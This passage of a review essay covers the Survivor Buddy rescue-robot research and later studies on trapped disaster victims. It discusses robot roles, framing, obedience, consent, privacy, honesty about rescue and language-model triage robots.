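The advice on framing is easier to follow. Designers should explain the robot's role whenever they can, and a robot that reaches someone unannounced could introduce itself in a few sentences. The researchers had not tested such introductions and recommended that others test them. An injured or confused person might not take in the explanation.

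Bethel's earlier finding that gentle movement and lights calmed people suggests that the robot could move calmly while a person spoke through it. The experiment did not include this combination. It might reduce fear without cutting the dependent off from the rescuers, and the robot would not have to present other people's advice as its own.

### The promised trials in the rubble

The team planned to repeat the experiment with the physical robot and with participants lying in realistic rubble. No known published trial did this for the three roles. Murphy's group published two experiments in mock disaster sites in 2014, but both were about movement.

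In the first, *Evaluation of Proxemic Scaling Functions for Social Robotics* (Henkel, Bethel and colleagues, 2014), 72 people met a rescue robot that continuously adjusted its movements to its distance from them. The results for comfort and stress favoured this robot over one that made no adjustment. This supports Bethel and Murphy's earlier advice to match a robot's behaviour to its distance from the victim.

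The second study used Survivor Buddy itself, with 93 participants and a script based on an emergency call. *Evaluation of Head Gaze Loosely Synchronized With Real-Time Synthetic Speech* (Srinivasan, Bethel and Murphy, 2014) compared three versions of the robot. In one, a person had timed its head movements to its speech in advance. In another, software timed them roughly as the robot spoke. In the third, the robot did not use gaze. People responded to the rough timing about as well as to the careful timing, and preferred both to no gaze. A robot could therefore use gaze acceptably in an unscripted conversation without an operator controlling its head.

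The group also watched a trained team of professional responders use a small robot with two-way sound and video to assess and monitor a role-player in a simulated building collapse (Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues, *Interacting with trapped victims using robots*, 2013). The exercise did not compare roles, but it led the researchers to recommend simpler controls and clearer signs of what the robot was doing.

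A later pair of exercises came closer to the question of 2011. Henkel, Suarez and colleagues (2016), in *Medical Field Exercise With a Social Telepresence Robot*, observed medical responders talking through a robot to people who played trapped victims. The players moved easily between treating the robot as a plain channel to the medic and treating it as a social being in its own right. This suggests that switching roles is less risky than the project team first feared. Designers also cannot fully decide a robot's role, because the person beside it may treat it as a companion anyway. The researchers warned that the robot could then draw attention away from the medic.

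### Later evidence for a human behind the robot

In *Where to look and who to be* (2013), Dole, Sirkin, Nass, Murphy and others tested the robot's identity again with people taking cover from a simulated earthquake. They varied whether the robot paid attention to the participant or to the surroundings, and whether participants believed that a person was controlling it. The robot generally drew the most positive responses when it focused on participants who thought they were dealing with a person.

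Another simulated-earthquake experiment gave the robot one of four identities. The paper's title states its main conclusion, *Robots need humans in the loop to improve the hopefulness of disaster survivors*. Both experiments fit the 2011 finding that contact with rescuers eased loneliness. They also weaken the case for making the social actor the default, even if it does reduce fear, because a trapped person may do better knowing that someone is there.

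How several controllers should share one robot remains an open question. *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a robot's head and gripper appear to be two separate agents. It compares this arrangement with a single robot and with two agents that share control of the whole body. A similar experiment could test whether a trapped person copes better when each controller has a distinct identity or when one consistent character speaks for them all.

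### Later evidence on framing and obedience

Framing does not always change what people say about a robot. In *A Study to Measure the Effect of Framing a Robot*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues introduced a small robot to 22 children aged three to seven, either as a new friend or as a machine. The two groups' questionnaire answers did not differ. The researchers still expected to find differences in behaviour and were analysing the videos. The sample was small, and a sorting game with a cuddly robot is very different from an emergency.

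Paul Robinette, a research engineer at the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), studied obedience under more pressure. Volunteers followed a robot to a conference room, and on some trips it guided them badly. They later opened the door to find smoke, and the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked one they had come in through. Every volunteer followed it, although Robinette had expected people to ignore a robot that had already proved unreliable.

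In the 2011 experiment, by contrast, people who had heard no explanation took the robot's advice barely more often than chance. Choosing between two relaxation videos is probably a poor guide to how people act when they think they are in danger. If trapped people behave more like Robinette's volunteers, rescuers may find it easier to get them to follow the robot's instructions than to question a mistaken one.

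## What is owed to a person who depends on the robot, 2009 to 2026

The dependent in Murphy's project is a trapped disaster victim who cannot walk away from the robot. They may be injured or confused, and the robot may be their only link to the outside. Groom and colleagues wrote that the stress can be severe enough to threaten the person's chances of a safe rescue. All the controllers could watch the dependent through the camera, but the dependent would see only what the controllers chose to show.

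A trapped person who depends on the robot cannot ask for a different one or shut it off, whereas a patient can usually change doctors and a customer can close a chatbot they distrust. Any protection for the trapped person therefore has to be in place before the robot goes in.

### Three laws of responsible robotics

In July 2009, the month the National Science Foundation grant began, Murphy and David Woods, an engineering professor at Ohio State University, published three laws of responsible robotics. They offered them as an alternative to the laws in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Asimov made the robot responsible for safety. Murphy and Woods moved most of the responsibility to people:

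1. People may not deploy a robot unless the humans and the robot, as one working system, meet "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics".
2. A robot must treat each person in a way that suits that person's role.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and the first two laws still hold.

In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods complained that the cultural view of robots had always been "anti-people, pro-robot".

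Murphy connected the laws to rescue robots in general. In *Beyond Asimov* (2009), a CRASAR blog post, she wrote that rescue robotics has "humans behind the robot and humans in front of the robot". Members of the Survivor Buddy circle also helped with the laws. Groom commented on a draft, and Bethel presented an early version at a workshop. But neither the post nor the published laws mention Survivor Buddy, so applying them to people who depend on it goes beyond what Murphy wrote.

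The first law would make the rescue agency answerable for everything the robot does while it is with a trapped victim, including what it tells them. A commander could not excuse a harmful instruction from the robot by blaming the software. The law also covers the people who operate the robot, so a well-built robot with an exhausted, untrained operator would not meet the standard.

The second law is harder to apply to a trapped person, who has no rank in the rescue even though it is for their sake. Murphy and Woods gave examples of how a robot might respond to people who exceed their authority. It might ignore a hacker, or politely ask someone to have a superior confirm an order. A trapped person might ask the robot to turn its camera away, or to call their daughter before the doctor. Someone has to decide in advance which of these requests the robot grants at once and which a controller may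 refuse.

*Bridging the Ethical Gap* (IEEE Intelligent Systems, 2016) later objected that these laws, like Asimov's, assume a robot can make moral decisions. The wording of the second and third laws suggests this, since both say what a robot must do. But designers can build in a rule such as "turn the camera away when asked" without the robot having to judge anything, and the first law is addressed to people.

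### Whose side is the robot on?

The grant abstract on Grantome predicted that dependents would see the robot as their advocate, but it did not propose giving them any say over what the controllers used the robot for.

This would hardly matter in most rescues, because everyone wants the person out alive, but it matters when rescuers have to weigh that person's life against others'. A commander may pull the team back because a wall is shifting, or send it to another victim with a better chance of survival. The controllers might then use the robot, which has sounded like a friend for six hours, to keep the person quiet while the team leaves.

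The abstract also lists hostage negotiation as a use for this kind of robot, and there the interests diverge much more sharply. It gives no details, but a police negotiator might spend hours building rapport with a hostage-taker through the robot while its camera and microphone show the tactical team where the man is standing and whether he has put down his gun. The negotiator may be sincere, and the rapport may well end the siege peacefully, but if it does not, the robot the hostage-taker came to trust will have helped the police storm the room.

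Human helpers also have divided loyalties. A paramedic beside a crash victim answers to an incident commander, but few people would call the paramedic's kindness a trick. A trapped person and the rescuers also want much the same thing, unlike a hostage-taker and the police. An advocate with no ties to the rescuers could do little to help someone who needs to be dug out.

This defence is largely right, but a paramedic has professional duties to the patient that a commander cannot simply cancel. A robot has no such duties, so a person should take them on. One controller, probably the medic, could be assigned to speak for the dependent whenever the commander makes a decision that affects them. The robot could then truthfully introduce that person as someone on the dependent's side. Police could not honestly make the same promise to a hostage-taker, and they should not use a friendly robot to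 imply it.

### Obedience and consent

The 2011 experiment treated following the robot's advice as one sign of trust. Groom and colleagues did this because a rescue may depend on the person following instructions, or physically following the robot out of danger. But people can obey without trusting, especially when they see no alternative, and a patient can trust a doctor and still refuse an operation.

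The robot gave no reason for departing from the usual advice, and after each choice it announced, "Decision noted. Taking action." Nothing was at stake because the choices were about relaxation videos. If the choice were about a drug or a tourniquet, going along with such an exchange would hardly count as informed consent.

The case for obedience is still serious, because a robot that trapped people reliably obeyed could save some of them. A person who pulls at the wrong piece of metal can bring the ceiling down, and an engineer who sees it happening has no time to explain. A trapped person may also be in no state to weigh the options, and doctors already treat emergency patients who are unable to consent.

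That argument covers urgent warnings, but most of a ten-hour wait is not urgent. Controllers usually have time to give a one-sentence reason and ask the trapped person to agree. They have a great deal of power over a frightened person if they can also cut off music, pictures and calls, and they should never use these to reward cooperation. They should accept a refusal if the person understands the risk and would be the only one to bear it.

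In 2011 a perfect score meant following all six pieces of advice, regardless of their quality. Future experiments could include some bad advice. A good rescue robot would persuade people to follow good advice and still be easy to contradict when it was wrong. Making it easy to contradict will probably be harder, since Robinette's volunteers followed a robot that had already misled them.

### Concern that nobody feels

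A robot that slows down, dims its lights and speaks softly seems to care about the person in front of it. In *Ethical Implications of Artificial Expression of Emotion by Social Robots* (2021), van Maris warns that people may assume the robot understands their feelings and expect too much of it. Even specialists overestimate robots. In a CRASAR post, Murphy recalled a researcher telling the press that a robot obeyed Asimov's First Law because it avoided people, when it was avoiding sources of heat, which include people.

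Van Maris used surveys, laboratory experiments and longer field studies, focusing on older adults, to find out whether a robot's displays of emotion do harm in practice. Some deception and attachment may have occurred, but the effect on people was small. This is somewhat reassuring, but the participants did not depend on the robot for survival. A person trapped under rubble who overestimates a robot's abilities may count on it to notice that they are bleeding.

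But calm has medical value, and Bethel's participants were calmer with the gentler robots. A nurse who speaks kindly at the end of a bad shift is not lying. The calming effect may not require a false belief. If Nass was right that people respond socially to machines they know have no feelings, a survivor who knows the robot has none should still find a slow approach less frightening than a fast one.

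The 2011 experiment offers some support for being open, since participants who first heard an explanation of the robot's role were more confident of rescue. But the explanation covered who controlled the robot and did not mention feelings, so the harm from admitting that the robot has none is unknown, though probably small.

Designers could reasonably allow a gentle manner and forbid false statements. The robot can move slowly and speak softly without claiming anything about its inner life. Saying "I am worried about you" would make such a claim, so that can be left to a medic who is worried.

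Some researchers deceive people in a different way, by hiding the robot's human operator. In *Empathic Grounding* (2024), 18 people described a painful experience to a robot they thought was automated. A researcher was controlling it from another room and told them so only afterwards. A disaster victim might die before being told. In *What helps, what hinders?*, focus groups discussing a robot for group therapy with people who have dementia listed this kind of hidden control among their ethical concerns.

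### Pictures, promises and calls home

By 2021 only about half a dozen peer-reviewed papers had dealt mainly with the ethics of rescue robots. Their main themes included fairness, safety, privacy and responsibility, but not divided loyalty or displayed emotion.

In *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue*, Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues drew on workshops with people who had a stake in rescue robots. They argued that the benefits of gathering personal information in an emergency largely outweigh the harm, provided that rescue organisations keep the information to themselves and use it only for the rescue.

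Survivor Buddy could have gathered a great deal of it, from close-up video of someone bleeding or half-dressed to whatever they told a doctor or a husband. The condition is a good one, but it partly conflicts with another of Murphy and Woods's recommendations, that robots carry recorders, like the black boxes on aircraft, so that investigators can reconstruct what went wrong. A recording of a failed rescue is useful evidence, but it may also show the last hours of someone's life. An agency could routinely record the robot's movements, commands and faults, and store any video of the person separately with much tighter access. It cannot rely on existing rules to settle this. Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) found in *BMC Medical Ethics* that humanitarian data-protection guidelines do not adequately address the risks of processing data with AI.

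Honesty about the rescue is harder. The simulated robot of 2011 told everyone that rescuers were on their way. In a real collapse this may be untrue, or may become untrue later. Controllers will be tempted to promise rescue anyway, because hope may help a person survive. But someone who might die has a strong interest in knowing that, if only to leave a message for their children. A lie would also have been easy to discover, because Survivor Buddy offered live television news and a reporter might have announced that the search had stopped. Controllers can avoid both cruelty and false promises by saying what the team is doing now and when they will next be in touch.

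Calls home need some preparation. The trapped person should decide who sees them, and relatives should be warned what they will see. A relative may also be the first to mention that someone else in the building has died. A medic could speak to the family beforehand, but asking them to conceal a death would involve them in a deception they might regret.

### When contact fails

Radio contact in rubble is unreliable. Murphy and Woods complained that designers still treated a lost signal as a surprise, and that even a basic response, such as returning to the starting point, was not standard. Returning would be the wrong response for a robot keeping someone company, because the person would watch their only link to the outside world drive off without explanation. A better default is to stay in place with a light on, play a recorded message about the lost connection and offer music stored on board.

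The third law's requirement of smooth transfers of control applies here. When the signal drops, control passes from a person to the robot's software, so designers should plan for what the robot can do alone and for the return of contact. Control also passes at a change of shift, when the new medic needs to know what the last one promised. If the battery is running down or the rescuers need the robot elsewhere, a controller should tell the dependent before the robot leaves.

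### Rescue robots that can talk

In 2009 software could not hold an open-ended conversation, so the company Survivor Buddy offered had to come from people. By 2026 ordinary chatbots could talk for hours. *HRI Challenges Influencing Low Usage of Robotic Systems in Disaster Response* (2024) proposes using such tools to give victims moral support, because they are tireless and can adapt to a person's emotional needs, and calls for care over the ethics. This was a proposal, and the talking robots that researchers have tested on mock victims had the narrower job of assessing injuries.

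*ARTEMIS* (Senthilkumaran, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-legged robot that walks up to a person, asks about their main symptoms and assigns one of five levels of urgency. Its speech software was basic and worked only in English. The team tested it in a computer simulation and in a controlled outdoor setting. The reported accuracy, 74% overall and 99% for the most critical patients, comes from hospital emergency records. Only 0.1% of those records were critical cases, so the team generated synthetic critical cases to balance the data. The figures therefore show little about how well the robot could question a frightened person in the dark.

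A team at the University of Pennsylvania built a larger system for the DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that finds casualties and wheeled robots that drive up to them. Each ground robot plays instructions through a speaker and records the replies. A vision-language model, an AI that handles images and text, then checks the pictures and sound for signs of injury. The team took part in mock disasters in the US state of Georgia in March and October 2025. The system prompts casualties to speak so that it can assess them, and keeping them company is not part of its task.

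Such assessments are still unreliable. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) reports on two mock missions in the same competition, with 11 and 9 casualties. Computer vision models alone got 14% of the overall triage assessments right. Combining their outputs using expert-written rules raised this to 53%. A robot that is wrong about half the time can still help a medic decide where to look first, but it should not tell casualties how badly hurt they are.

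Other rescue robots use language models mainly to help the people operating them. Students at Murphy's university built a robot dog that uses one to interpret camera images and find its way, and it also takes voice commands, according to Texas A&M University's *Meet the AI Robot Dog Built to Save Lives* (2025). The robot in *The Perception, Decision-Making, and Execution of the Centipede-Like Rescue Robot* (2026) uses one for high-level control. In October 2026 Mitsubishi Electric demonstrated AI meant to help rescue robots hear survivors, according to Ubergizmo's *Mitsubishi Electric’s New AI Helps Rescue Robots Hear Survivors After Disasters* (2026). Better hearing would also help a chatbot talk with a survivor over the noise of drilling.

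The evidence on comfort comes from settings safer than a disaster site. For *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients kept diaries about using language models while they sought medical care. All of them mentioned emotional support, and more than half of the daily entries referred to it. One patient, who was alarmed whenever a doctor frowned, found the model gentler. But these patients had chosen to use a chatbot and could also see a doctor.

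Putting a language model into a robot may bring new problems. *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Lee and Mutlu, 2024) compared such a robot with text and voice assistants in a study of 32 people. The robot was good at building a connection, but it was weaker at logical communication and could make people anxious. Those are serious faults in a robot that has to give a trapped person clear instructions.

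If the robot speaks fluently, a survivor may also believe that a doctor is speaking when nobody is listening. The robot should therefore make clear whether a person is on the line, and the survivor should be able to ask for one. Providing that person is the difficult part. *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts* (Mott, 2024) studied robots that therapists operate remotely in their work with children. It found that human oversight helped to limit the emotional risks, and it recommended giving such robots little autonomy. A rescue agency could follow that advice for one person in a collapsed garage. After a large earthquake, there may be far more trapped people than medics, and some of them may have only software to talk to. That would probably be better than having nobody, as long as the software identified itself as software and passed anything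 medical to the first available person.
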